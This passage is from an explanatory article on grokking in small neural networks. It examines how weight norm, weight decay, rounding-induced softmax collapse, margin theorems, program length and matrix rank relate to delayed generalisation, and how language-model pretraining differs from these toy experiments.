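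But the comparison left out values of λ below 1. In their free runs at λ = 0.3, networks grokked at a norm of about 63, the same norm as under the clamp at ρ = 1.15. If grokking time is proportional to 1/λ, those networks took about 3.3 times as long as networks at λ = 1. Networks clamped at ρ = 1.15 also took 3.3 times as long as those clamped at ρ = 1. This is only a rough check, but weaker weight decay may well produce the same delay as the clamp. Truong and colleagues found that it did on sparse parity, for both high and low norms.

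Such a match would be expected if weight decay changes the time to grok largely by changing the norm, so it would not show that the norm is a by-product.

None of these experiments manipulated the circuits. In free training, the embedding concentrated on a few frequencies while the norm was falling, but Truong and colleagues treat this only as a match in timing.

Howe changed what the network learned by adding a term to the loss that rewards it for representing certain pairs of numbers in similar ways. When the term grouped pairs by their sum, 22 of 30 networks grokked within 50,000 steps, even though the term had raised their norm to two to three times its usual value. The 15 failed networks described earlier were a control for this experiment and followed the same norms step by step without the added term.

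When the term grouped pairs at random, none of 20 networks grokked. Neither the norm nor the size of the logits distinguished these networks from the successful ones, so keeping the logits moderate is not enough: to generalise, a network also has to form useful features. A loss that encourages such features can outweigh the disadvantage of a high norm.

Howe also combined the correct groups with a clamp at a norm of 45, close to the usual norm after grokking. All ten networks grokked, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times over ordinary training. The speed-up is the joint effect of the clamp and the added term, so it doesn't measure the effect of the low norm alone.

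### Can the norm predict which networks will grok?

If a high norm means a long wait, the norm early in training might predict which networks will grok. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares nine learning rules, or ways of calculating and applying weight changes. Some followed the true gradient, while others replaced or altered it. The researchers trained three networks with each rule on addition modulo 31. By epoch 300, all 27 networks had fitted the training set, but none got any test sum right.

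Five of the rules later led to grokking, and four did not within 15,000 epochs. At epoch 300 the total norms of the two groups overlapped, with values as high as 42.2 among the networks that later grokked and as low as 41.3 among those that didn't. By the end of training, the norms were 13 to 27 in the networks that grokked and 36 to 150 in the others.

A more specific measure worked better. The researchers estimated the norm of only the part of the weights that weight decay can remove without affecting the training answers, like the (1, −1) part in the two-weight network. At epoch 300, this norm was at most 22.0 in the networks that later grokked and at least 27.7 in the others.

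However, this did not give a general threshold. With ordinary gradients and weak weight decay, networks grokked despite a value of 31.3. The researchers also varied a rule that adds a fixed component to the gradient. Some of these networks grokked from a value of 24.9, while another did not meet the criterion from 18.6. Lower values generally went with better test accuracy, as the weight-decay account predicts, but the learning rule and its settings also affect the outcome.

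The norm is thus a cause of the delay in a limited sense. Small networks without normalisation layers grok later when their norm is held higher, mostly because their logits become larger. Over the range where the measurements are reliable, the norm determines when these networks grok but not whether they can. Weight decay can shorten the delay by lowering the norm, but the clamped networks generalised even though their norm did not fall.

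## Can a network grok without weight decay, or while its weights grow?

A network can do both. Power and colleagues' best-known network grokked without weight decay, and newer experiments have produced grokking in networks whose norm rose during training. These results refute two versions of the weight-decay account: that grokking requires weight decay, and that it requires a falling norm. Varma and colleagues' central claim is instead that training favours whichever circuit produces larger logits for the same norm. That can be true while the norm rises, provided the logits rise by more than the extra norm alone would explain.

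### How rounding errors stop learning

Many networks fail to grok without weight decay, including the one Nanda and colleagues trained. Prieto and colleagues traced such failures to the way computers store numbers.

Computers often store a network's numbers in 32 bits. At that precision, adding anything much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Barron and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns logits of 9, −9 and −9 to three possible answers, the first of which is correct. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all three before exponentiating, so the correct answer contributes 1 to the softmax total and each wrong answer contributes about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The total rounds to 1, so the correct answer gets a probability of exactly 1. The software then returns a loss of zero, when the true loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and the gradient for the correct logit is also zero.

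Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. It begins when the correct logit leads all the others combined by about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 36.7 in 64-bit.

Without weight decay, little prevents the logits from growing until they reach this limit. Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers, without weight decay, on different shares of the addition table modulo 113. With larger shares, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when softmax collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit arithmetic. With 40% of the table, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all, and 64-bit arithmetic did not help. As a further check, they blocked the gradient for the correct answers in a network that was already generalising, and its test accuracy stopped improving.

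Barron and colleagues removed the rounding error by rewriting the calculation so that it never adds the tiny terms to 1. They tested this on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61% at around step 1,250, when the network hit the 32-bit limit. The training loss then spiked and test accuracy fell to 23%. With the exact calculation, test accuracy kept rising to 85%.

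The spike comes from an interaction between rounding and Adam's running estimate of each gradient's usual size. While the gradients are rounded to zero, this estimate shrinks. When an example falls back below the limit, its gradient returns, and Adam divides it by the now very small estimate and takes a very large step.

Such spikes may explain some reports of grokking without weight decay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that researchers have seen test accuracy jump during unstable periods when the norm increases rapidly. Barron and colleagues argue that a spike can help by accident if the network has LayerNorm before its output layer and no weight decay. The spike enlarges the weights before the LayerNorm, which lowers the effective learning rate without changing the logits.

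### Grokking with a rising norm

To avoid softmax collapse, Prieto and colleagues used StableMax, a version of softmax that replaces the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With StableMax, the network that had been stuck at chance when trained on 40% of the addition table grokked without weight decay, and so did networks on two other standard tasks, including sparse parity. The weight norm rose substantially in all three cases. After the network learned addition, its output-layer weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, so this structure can form without weight decay to prune the others. Prieto and colleagues describe this last result as superficial because they examined only the overall pattern of frequencies.

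These runs show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. But they don't show that the general solution needs a larger norm than memorisation, because StableMax itself tends to produce very large logits. In the three-answer example, logits of 9, −9 and −9 give the correct answer a StableMax probability of only 0.98. To match ordinary softmax's loss on those logits, the network would need logits of about 8,100, −8,100 and −8,100. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, that takes weights almost ten times as large. Barron and colleagues found the same tendency in trained transformers, even with strong weight decay. On addition modulo 31, the correct logit exceeded the others by about 18 with exact cross-entropy and by more than 3,000 with StableMax.

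StableMax also changes the gradients, in addition to preventing rounding errors. With ordinary cross-entropy, an example's gradient shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident, but with StableMax it shrinks far more slowly. Stronger gradients from examples the network already gets right may therefore partly explain why grokking recovers. The exact cross-entropy used by Barron and colleagues is a cleaner test of rounding, but their run without weight decay generalised only partially, reaching 85%.

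### Removing the part of the gradient that scales the weights

Prieto and colleagues also attacked the growth of the logits directly. They removed the part of the gradient, g, that only scales up the existing weights, and kept the rest:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ) θ,

where θ·g is the sum of the products of matching entries. The remaining gradient is at right angles to the weight vector, so it changes the vector's direction but doesn't stretch it. They call this method ⊥Grad.

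A transformer trained with ⊥Grad and no weight decay learned subtraction modulo 113 without a long period of memorisation first. The version of ⊥Grad based on stochastic gradient descent reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On addition, ⊥Grad with AdamW generalised sooner than the best of the weight-decay settings tested.

The norm can't have fallen in the version that uses plain gradient steps. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles to θ slightly increases the squared norm, from ‖θ‖² to ‖θ‖² + η²‖g⊥‖². This is clear evidence that grokking doesn't need a falling norm, but it supports the claim about efficiency for the same reason as the clamped runs of Truong and colleagues, because a lower cross-entropy then requires a larger lead for nearly the same norm.

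Prieto and colleagues argue that the main effects of weight decay are to counteract the scaling of the weights and to keep the logits away from the point where rounding stops learning. They suggest that generalisation is delayed with weight decay, compared with ⊥Grad, because scaling up the weights at first lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the weight penalty. When that is no longer true, the network can reduce the total loss only by changing the direction of its weights.

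Weight decay doesn't always keep the logits below the rounding limit. With Adam's usual settings, it holds the correct logit's lead at about 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit. When Barron and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 with λ = 1, average test accuracy was 94% with the standard calculation and 100% with the exact one.

### Grokking with a teacher

*When Data Falls Short* reports grokking with too little data for ordinary training to succeed, and the weight norm again rose. The method was distillation, in which a student network learns to match the probabilities produced by a teacher network. The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had already grokked addition modulo 113. The student learned addition modulo 107 from both the teacher's probabilities and the correct answers, using StableMax only for the correct answers.

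When trained on 20% of the table, networks without a teacher did not grok within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. Networks with a teacher generalised quickly in both cases, although weight decay improved their final accuracy. Without weight decay, their norm rose throughout training. The researchers conclude that circuit efficiency can't explain grokking, because the networks that generalised ended with a larger norm than they started with.

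That conclusion doesn't follow, because efficiency is a comparison of norms at equal logits. The logits almost certainly differed between the start and end of training here, since making them very large lowers the loss under StableMax.

The critical dataset size applies to networks that learn from the answers alone, but the teacher's probabilities gave the student information from a network that had already learned to add. The two tasks are also closely related. About half of all pairs of numbers below 107 sum to less than 107, so their answers are the same under both moduli.

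The student's dataset may not have been below the critical size. It had about 2,290 sums, 20% of the table, and Varma and colleagues' network eventually generalised fully from only 1,532 sums modulo 113. The networks without a teacher failed to generalise within 30,000 steps, but that doesn't show that memorisation was the more efficient solution.

### Grokking with squared error

Networks trained with squared-error loss provide a different kind of counterexample. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to how a network starts training. In the lazy regime, the network fits its training examples by recombining the features it started with, much as a kernel method does. In the rich regime, it learns new features. The network groks if it fits the training set in the lazy regime and learns useful features only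 later.

They say this requires initial features that suit the task badly, a network that starts in the lazy regime, and a dataset large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that training and test loss fall together. None of these conditions involves weight decay or the norm that a finished circuit needs.

Researchers can change the delay by changing how lazy the network is at the start. *Position* (2025), which uses simplified linear networks to explain the behaviour of larger ones, describes several ways to do this: starting with smaller weights, scaling down the network's output and scaling up the targets. Each forces the weights to change more before the network can fit the training examples. All of them can remove the delay, so the paper interprets grokking as the result of a poor starting point.

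Prieto and colleagues found limits to this explanation. In a shallow network trained with squared error and no weight decay, a multiplier on the output controlled how late the network generalised. In networks with more than one hidden layer, or with cross-entropy, the multiplier changed how soon the network fitted its training data, but no value made it grok. Some networks evidently leave the lazy regime without weight decay more easily than others. Prieto and colleagues attribute the failures under cross-entropy to softmax collapse.

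### Why growing weights can still favour an efficient circuit

The strongest defence of the circuit-efficiency explanation is that gradient descent tends towards efficient solutions even without weight decay. Lyu and Li (2019) proved a theorem about this in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, before anyone had reported grokking.

For each training example, take the correct logit minus the largest wrong one. Let m be the smallest of these gaps over the whole training set. In a ReLU network of κ layers without bias terms, m grows as the κth power of the weights, as the logits do, so Lyu and Li divide it by the same power of the norm:

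normalised margin = m / ‖θ‖^κ.

If doubling the weights of a three-layer network raises its norm from 10 to 20 and its margin from 5 to 40, the normalised margin stays at 0.005. The normalised margin can rise only if the weights change direction, meaning that their sizes change relative to one another.

A network with a higher normalised margin needs less norm to reach the same margin. If the normalised margin of a three-layer network rises eightfold, the norm needed falls by half. This is very close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency, but they compare average logits, while the normalised margin depends on the training example with the smallest gap.

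The theorem has four conditions:

- Scaling the weights by c scales the logits by a fixed power of c. This is exact for ReLU networks without bias terms but only approximate for transformers.
- The loss has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does, so that it shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.
- The network already classifies every training example correctly, with a training loss below a fixed threshold.
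- Training follows gradient flow. Lyu and Li also cover ordinary gradient descent with small enough steps, but only for networks whose output is a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

Under these conditions, the training loss approaches zero and the norm grows without limit. A smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls, and it rises whenever the weights change direction. The smoothed and exact margins converge as training continues. Gradient descent therefore tends to increase the margin relative to the norm, even without weight decay.

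The weights converge in direction to a candidate solution to the problem of minimising the norm while giving every training example a margin of at least 1. Very weak weight decay favours the same kind of solution. But the theorem guarantees only that the candidate satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard first-order test for an optimum. The candidate may not have the smallest norm, so a network could remain at a memorising solution that also satisfies these conditions.

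The theorem also doesn't imply that the smallest-norm solution is correct. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* gives an example where it is wrong. The researchers used weak weight decay to train a simple network in which a small norm favours answers based on only a few inputs. When the true rule depended on three inputs out of 100,000, the network grokked. When the rule depended on many inputs, the network first reached 100% test accuracy and much later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for that task. The researchers call this misgrokking. In both cases the network moved towards a solution with a smaller norm.

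### How slow is the preference without weight decay?

Under plain gradient descent, the norm can grow too slowly to matter. As the predictions of a network of the kind Lyu and Li studied become more confident, its training loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, and its gradient becomes very small. The norm grows in proportion to (log t)^(1/κ). For a three-layer network, where κ = 3, training from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 would increase the norm by only about 26% late in training.

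*Dichotomy* gives a direct comparison for addition modulo 97. The researchers trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the table by gradient descent with cross-entropy. With a learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, test accuracy jumped after roughly 10 million steps. Multiplying the steps by the learning rate gives a training time of about 20,000.

Without weight decay, test accuracy also rose to 100%, but gradually, between training times of 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers could reach such times only by dividing the learning rate by the loss, which made the steps enormous as the loss shrank. At the original learning rate, even the start of this rise would have taken about 5 × 10¹⁰² steps. Boursier and colleagues say the transition is typically much later and less sharp without weight decay.

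Adam shortens the wait by rescaling the gradients, so a weight can keep changing by normal-sized steps when its gradient is tiny, until the gradient falls below the small constant ε. Prieto and colleagues found that too large an ε could stop grokking even before softmax collapse. They could not produce grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, because many updates became so small that rounding left the weights unchanged. These effects help explain why some networks grok without weight decay in an ordinary number of steps while others appear never to grok.

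Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without weight decay makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent is itself biased in the same direction as weight decay, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects. Weaker weight decay would then lengthen the delay, but removing it would not make the delay infinite.

In the March 2026 sweep by Truong and colleagues, weight decay seems to have determined the grokking delay almost alone between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. If gradient descent had added noticeably to the pressure from weight decay, its share would have been larger when weight decay was weaker, and those networks would have grokked sooner than the 1/λ rule implies. The delay multiplied by λ would then have been smaller at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1, but it was somewhat larger.

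Yet the clamped networks grokked in a few thousand steps with weight decay having almost no effect. They probably differed because the clamp kept their logits moderate. Without a clamp or weight decay, gradient descent makes the logits grow, which shrinks the cross-entropy gradient and so weakens gradient descent's bias towards efficient circuits. If so, weight decay also helps maintain that bias, and the two pressures can't simply be added as if they were independent.

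### Which counterexamples does the theorem cover?

Most of the experiments without weight decay break at least one of Lyu and Li's conditions.

| Experiment without weight decay | Loss | Main departure from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 in *Dichotomy* | Cross-entropy | None of importance: small steps approximate gradient flow |
| a² + b² modulo 97, Barron and colleagues | Exact cross-entropy | Adam-type optimiser |
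| ⊥Grad, Prieto and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Altered gradient |
| StableMax, Prieto and colleagues | StableMax | No exponential tail |
| Distillation, *When Data Falls Short* | StableMax plus matching a teacher | No exponential tail, and extra information |
| Lazy-to-rich transition, Kumar and colleagues | Squared error | The loss can reach zero at a finite norm |

The reply works best for cross-entropy, where it explains why a network could move from memorising to generalising while its norm rises, and why this change usually takes so long. Applying it to Adam requires another assumption, because an Adam-type optimiser may increase the margin relative to the largest weight rather than to the parameter norm.

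Only a looser version of the argument applies to StableMax. At a fixed norm, a network still lowers its loss by making the correct logits larger relative to the wrong ones, but no theorem here shows that it will approach the largest possible normalised margin. The experiments don't settle the question either, because neither Prieto and colleagues nor *When Data Falls Short* compared the norms of memorising and generalising circuits at equal logits.

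The reply fails for squared error, which penalises logits that overshoot their targets, so a growing margin can't drive the network towards the rule. *Dichotomy* proves a similar result for squared error, in which the network moves to a candidate for the smallest-norm solution that fits the data, but that theorem requires weight decay.

Other pressures, such as noise in the labels, can take the place of weight decay. *Dichotomy* describes a simple network trained with squared error and no weight decay, with fresh random noise added to the training labels at every step. The true rule depends on only a few of the inputs. The network first settles on a solution that fits the original labels but generalises badly. The noise then moves it towards flatter solutions, around which the loss curves less steeply, and these generalise. This happens without any direct pressure on the norm. It takes a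 number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps.

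## Is a solution with small weights also a compact algorithm?

The weight-decay argument is about the norm of the weights, and a network with small weights does not necessarily have a short description or few working parts. The argument is often read as showing that training prefers short programs, but that conclusion needs another step.

### Norm and program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The same measure applies to strings. A short program can print a million 1s, but a million random bits almost always need a program about as long as the string itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. No general procedure can calculate K.

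Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one class of networks, the smallest norm needed to compute a function is tied to K(f). Every weight in these networks is a whole multiple of a fixed spacing, δ. For the usual parameter norm, the theorem is

smallest ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit. It has several conditions:

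- The spacing δ and the largest allowed weight are the same for all networks, however complex the function.
- The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block over and over and gains one position of memory at each pass. With enough passes it can run any program.
- The network computes f exactly, on every possible input, and can be as wide as necessary.

The proof works by counting nonzero weights. Each has a size of at least δ, so if a network has N of them, ‖θ‖²/δ² is at least N. A program can describe the network by listing where these weights are, using about log₂ N bits for each, so K(f) is at most about N log₂ N. In the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zeros and δs in a large matrix, then adds a small mechanism that reads and runs it. The construction needs only about K/log₂ K nonzero weights.

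The two sides converge slowly. For a program of a million bits, Musat's matrix has about 7.5 times as many nonzero weights as the formula gives. The factor is 2.9 for a billion bits and 2.1 for a trillion. The construction doesn't work below 65,536 bits, and a program for addition modulo 113 needs perhaps a few hundred bits. A better construction might converge faster, but we can't use an equality that holds only in the limit to rank two short programs.

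Ungrokking suggests that, at this scale, the solution with the smaller norm is not always the shorter program. Storing one answer modulo 113 takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits, so a table of 390 answers takes about 2,700 bits, several times as many as the rule needs. Yet when Varma and colleagues cut the training set of grokked networks to as few as 390 examples, the networks went back to memorising. If weight decay favoured the shorter program, they should have kept the rule.

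The theorem also concerns only networks that minimise the loss plus weight penalty. Musat shows that such a network compresses the training data almost optimally in the limit, provided λ grows with the complexity of the task, but does not show that training reaches one. Most transformers also do not loop, and for networks without loops Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that ties the norm to the number of logic gates needed to approximate a function. Needing few gates is a different kind of compactness from having a short program, because a short program with a loop can expand into a very large number of gates.

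### Copies of a circuit

In Musat's networks, a second copy of a circuit always adds unnecessary norm. If the circuit's weights are all δ, they can't shrink any further, so two copies have twice the squared norm of one. Ordinary training allows much smaller weights, so several weak copies can together produce the same output as one strong copy.

The two-circuit model gives the cost of sharing. What follows is a calculation from that model, not a result that Varma and colleagues report. In the model, a circuit that contributes a logit of w has a squared norm of w^(2/κ)·P². If n identical copies with separate weights contribute w/n each, their combined squared norm is

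n·(w/n)^(2/κ)·P² = n^(1−2/κ) · w^(2/κ)·P².

Duplication therefore multiplies the squared norm by n^(1−2/κ).

| Copies | κ = 1 | κ = 1.2 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1 | 2.15 |

Copies lower the norm when κ is below 2, raise it when κ is above 2, and leave it unchanged when κ = 2. In the last case, for example, a ReLU neuron with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 4 multiplies a positive input by 16 and has a squared norm of 32. Two neurons whose weights are all √8 multiply the input by 8 each, so their outputs also sum to 16 times the input, and their squared norms of 16 add up to 32.

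If κ is below 2, as ungrokking suggests, weight decay favours a network with as many copies of the algorithm as will fit. The copies don't change the function, so K(f) stays the same. But the network is less compact for anyone trying to find the mechanism inside it, because the same algorithm runs in many places.

### Few frequencies or all of them?

The rotation algorithm allows a similar choice, since each frequency can do the addition by itself. Frequencies differ in which wrong answers they barely separate from the right one. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of the 56 available frequencies.

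In the simplified network of Morwani and colleagues, by contrast, the solution with the largest margin for its norm uses every frequency. Using all of them increases the right answer's lead over the closest wrong answer. With all 56 frequencies at equal strength, the right answer modulo 113 scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, a lead of just over 1 per frequency. With the transformer's five frequencies, the right answer to 60 + 70 leads the wrong answer 25 by only 0.72 per frequency.

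The result also depends on the cubed norms that Morwani and colleagues use. Their network's output grows as the cube of its weights (κ = 3), so splitting a neuron into weaker copies leaves the sum of cubed norms unchanged, as they prove. With the usual squared norms, splitting a neuron into two copies would increase the sum by 26%.

The transformer's use of five frequencies is hard to reconcile with a κ below 2, because a solution that uses many more frequencies should then need only a small parameter norm. Either the two-circuit model is too simple to explain both ungrokking and the choice of frequencies, or training settles on a few frequencies early and never reaches the solution that uses more.

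Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found both patterns on addition modulo 97. In their transformers, about four frequencies held 90% of the embedding's Fourier power. In networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons, about 45 of the 48 frequencies were needed to account for 99%. Both kinds of network generalised. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the difference mainly to architecture. The transformer passes both numbers through one shared embedding, where each frequency takes up two directions, one for its cosine and one for its sine. The simpler network reads the two numbers separately, so each frequency needs four directions.

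### The same function at different norms

A network's norm can change without any change in the function it computes. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. The weights into the neuron can therefore be multiplied by c, and the weights out of it divided by c, without affecting the rest of the network. A neuron with an incoming weight of 8 and an outgoing weight of 2 computes the same function as one with two weights of 4, but its squared norm is 68 instead of 32. Weights of 80 and 0.2 would also give the same function, with a squared norm of about 6,400.

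Weight decay tends to even out the norms of the two layers, so part of a fall in total norm may come from this rebalancing rather than from a change of algorithm. Comparisons of the norm before and after grokking in a single run do not separate these two effects.

### What does AdamW keep small?

So far, "small weights" has meant a small sum of squares, but AdamW can instead limit the size of each weight. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW uses the whole dataset at every step and converges, the point it reaches satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for minimising the training loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

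The bound comes from how Adam rescales gradients. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about η per step, however small the gradient is. Weight decay subtracts ηλ times the weight per step. The two cancel when the weight reaches 1/λ, and a weight can settle at a smaller size only if its gradient vanishes.

Suppose one solution has a single weight of 10 and another has 400 weights of 1, with all other weights zero. The sums of squares are 100 and 400, so a squared penalty favours the first solution. AdamW with λ = 0.5, however, limits each weight to 2, which rules out the first solution and allows the second, so AdamW can favour a solution with many more nonzero weights.

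The theorem requires a smooth loss and a learning rate that never rises and does not fall too quickly. Adam's running average of squared gradients must also discount past values no faster than its running average of gradients does. Xie and Li don't prove that AdamW converges, and they leave out the small constant ε.

Grokking experiments may be far from this limit. In the March 2026 sweep by Truong and colleagues, the squared norm after grokking averaged 266 at λ = 1, so no more than about 266 weights in a typical network could have reached the bound of 1. Barron and colleagues showed that AdamW behaves like a squared penalty again once gradients fall far below ε, so the kind of smallness it favours can change during a run.

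### Rank during grokking

Another way to measure compactness is to count the directions a weight matrix uses. Every matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of their total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

A matrix with ten equally strong directions and no others has an effective rank of 10. The effective rank is 1.38 for a matrix with only two directions, whose shares are 0.9 and 0.1.

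Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank in 30 transformers trained with λ = 1, 29 of which grokked. All 29 fitted their training data within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The effective rank of the matrix feeding the neurons began to fall about 1,900 steps before the network reached 95%, when test accuracy averaged 34%. It fell most steeply about 900 steps after the network reached 95%, whether the network grokked early or late. Compression therefore overlaps with the rise in test accuracy, but most of it comes afterwards.

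After step 4,000, this effective rank fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked and by 15–23% in seven that only memorised. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, which may explain part of the difference.

A matrix can also seem to use fewer directions than it does. In the squaring networks, Mehendale and Chopra deleted the weakest directions of the first layer until test accuracy suffered. Shortly after grokking, the number needed to keep 99% of the accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 out of 128. But keeping the outputs within 10% of their original values still took about 122, because the networks had become more confident and their outputs could change more before any answer flipped. In the transformers, the number of directions needed to keep outputs this close did fall, from between 27 and 53 per matrix to about 8 to 13, as memorisation faded.

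Weight decay does not always lower the rank. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that large amounts of it lower the rank strongly, and that no low-rank solution seems to develop without it. In the squaring networks of Mehendale and Chopra, it had the opposite effect. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the norm of the first layer rose from 726 to 1,040 while its effective rank fell from 115 to 105, as only the strongest directions were growing. When Mehendale and Chopra continued the same runs with a larger ε, which weakened the late updates, the norm fell to 658 and the effective rank rose to 118. Weight decay restrained the growth of the strongest directions, so smaller weights went with a higher rank.

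### Does forcing a network to be compact make it grok?

If falling rank caused grokking, limiting the rank from the start should make grokking happen earlier. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a matrix by writing it as the product of two thinner ones. Factoring a matrix this way changes how the network trains even when the rank isn't limited, so they compared each rank-limited network with one that had the same matrix factored at full rank. Each row of the table covers five runs per matrix. The average grokking step includes only the runs that grokked within 25,000 steps.

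| Rank limit | Neuron input: grokked | Average step | Embedding: grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The low averages in some rows include only the few runs that succeeded, so they don't show that a rank limit speeds up grokking. The full-rank comparison matters most in the squaring networks, where splitting the matrix without limiting its rank cut the time to grok from about 12,500 steps to 1,700. With a rank limit of 32, these networks took about 4,100 steps, which is about a third of the time with the unsplit matrix but two and a half times as long as with the split matrix and no limit.

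A fully trained transformer needs only about 13 directions in its neuron input matrix and 8 in its embedding. Most of the rank limits allowed that solution but made it harder to reach. Networks may need spare directions while learning, even if they don't use them afterwards. The limits applied from the first training step, so the experiment does not test whether reducing the rank after memorisation would help. Some of the failed runs might have grokked with more time.

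DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, come closer to measuring program length. They round a network's weights and drop weak directions as far as they can without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compress the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The file's size is an upper estimate of the network's complexity. On four kinds of arithmetic modulo 113, this estimate rose during memorisation and fell during generalisation. Without regularisation, it stayed high and the networks never generalised. Some of the fall may reflect growing confidence, because when a network has a larger margin, making its weights rougher changes its loss less.

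DeMoss and colleagues argue that the norm is a poor substitute for this measure because a small norm limits the range of the weights but not their precision. A positive weight of up to 8, stored to the nearest 1/1,024, can hold 13 bits. Lowering the maximum to 1 removes only three of them.

They also trained networks with a penalty on the entropy in the effective-rank formula, and report that their method causes grokking. This doesn't contradict the rank caps, because the method also added noise to the weights and used weight decay with λ = 1, and weight decay alone was enough for grokking on the same tasks. But adding the penalty and the noise produced networks with lower rank and smaller files than weight decay alone, so even on tasks where weight decay leads to the right rule, it leaves the network less compact than it could be.

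## How does language-model pretraining differ from the grokking experiments?

Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, throughout a huge collection of text. They commonly use the same loss and optimiser as in the addition experiments, but the weight-decay argument also depends on four features of those experiments:

- The network sees the same examples thousands of times.
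- Its training loss falls almost to zero.
- Two clearly separate kinds of solution fit the training data.
- The parameter norm sets the size of the logits.

Single-pass pretraining repeats few examples, and its loss stays far from zero. A model can probably fit text with a whole range of solutions, and normalisation layers weaken the link between parameter norm and logits.

### Most text appears only once

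Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,800 or so sums 40,000 times. In single-pass pretraining, a model trains on most documents about once. The collection is also large relative to the model. The usual compute-optimal ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, and many developers go far beyond it. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*). Ootani's addition network, by contrast, had 148 parameters for every training sum.

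In the toy argument, a memorising circuit forms because it lowers the loss each time its examples are repeated. If a document appears only once, storing it can lower the loss on later batches only if they contain similar text. A general rule can also lower the loss on text that isn't similar, so minimising the training loss favours the rule with or without weight decay.

In a single pass, training loss is also almost the same as test loss, because the model hasn't seen each batch before. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text. The gap between training loss and held-out loss was close to zero even without weight decay, so there was almost nothing for weight decay to correct. But the web contains many copies of some passages, such as software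 licences and famous quotations, and the toy argument may still apply to those.

### The loss stays well above zero

A language model's loss cannot fall almost to zero as an addition network's can. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the loss on their text would stay above about 1.69 per token, however large the model and dataset. At that loss, a model gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of e^(−1.69), or about 18%.

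Pretraining loss cannot reach zero because the same words can continue in different ways. Suppose one word follows a phrase 60% of the time and another follows it 40% of the time. A model achieves its lowest loss, 0.673, by predicting exactly those probabilities, which requires a gap of 0.41 between the two logits. Doubling the logits doubles this gap and raises the loss to 0.692. By contrast, doubling the logits always lowers the loss for a network that gets every sum right.

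The idea of circuit efficiency is hard to apply to pretraining because it makes sense only if larger logits are always better. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency is "not as well defined" in realistic settings, because the circuits there don't reach perfect training accuracy. One circuit might predict word endings and another might recall names. Even if both were scaled to the same average logit, they would reduce the loss by different amounts, so we couldn't tell from their norms which one weight decay favours.

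The high loss in pretraining also prevents weight decay from becoming almost the only influence on the weights, as it is on a zero-loss manifold. Single-pass pretraining normally stops while more text would still lower the loss, so the gradient is still making large changes to the weights.

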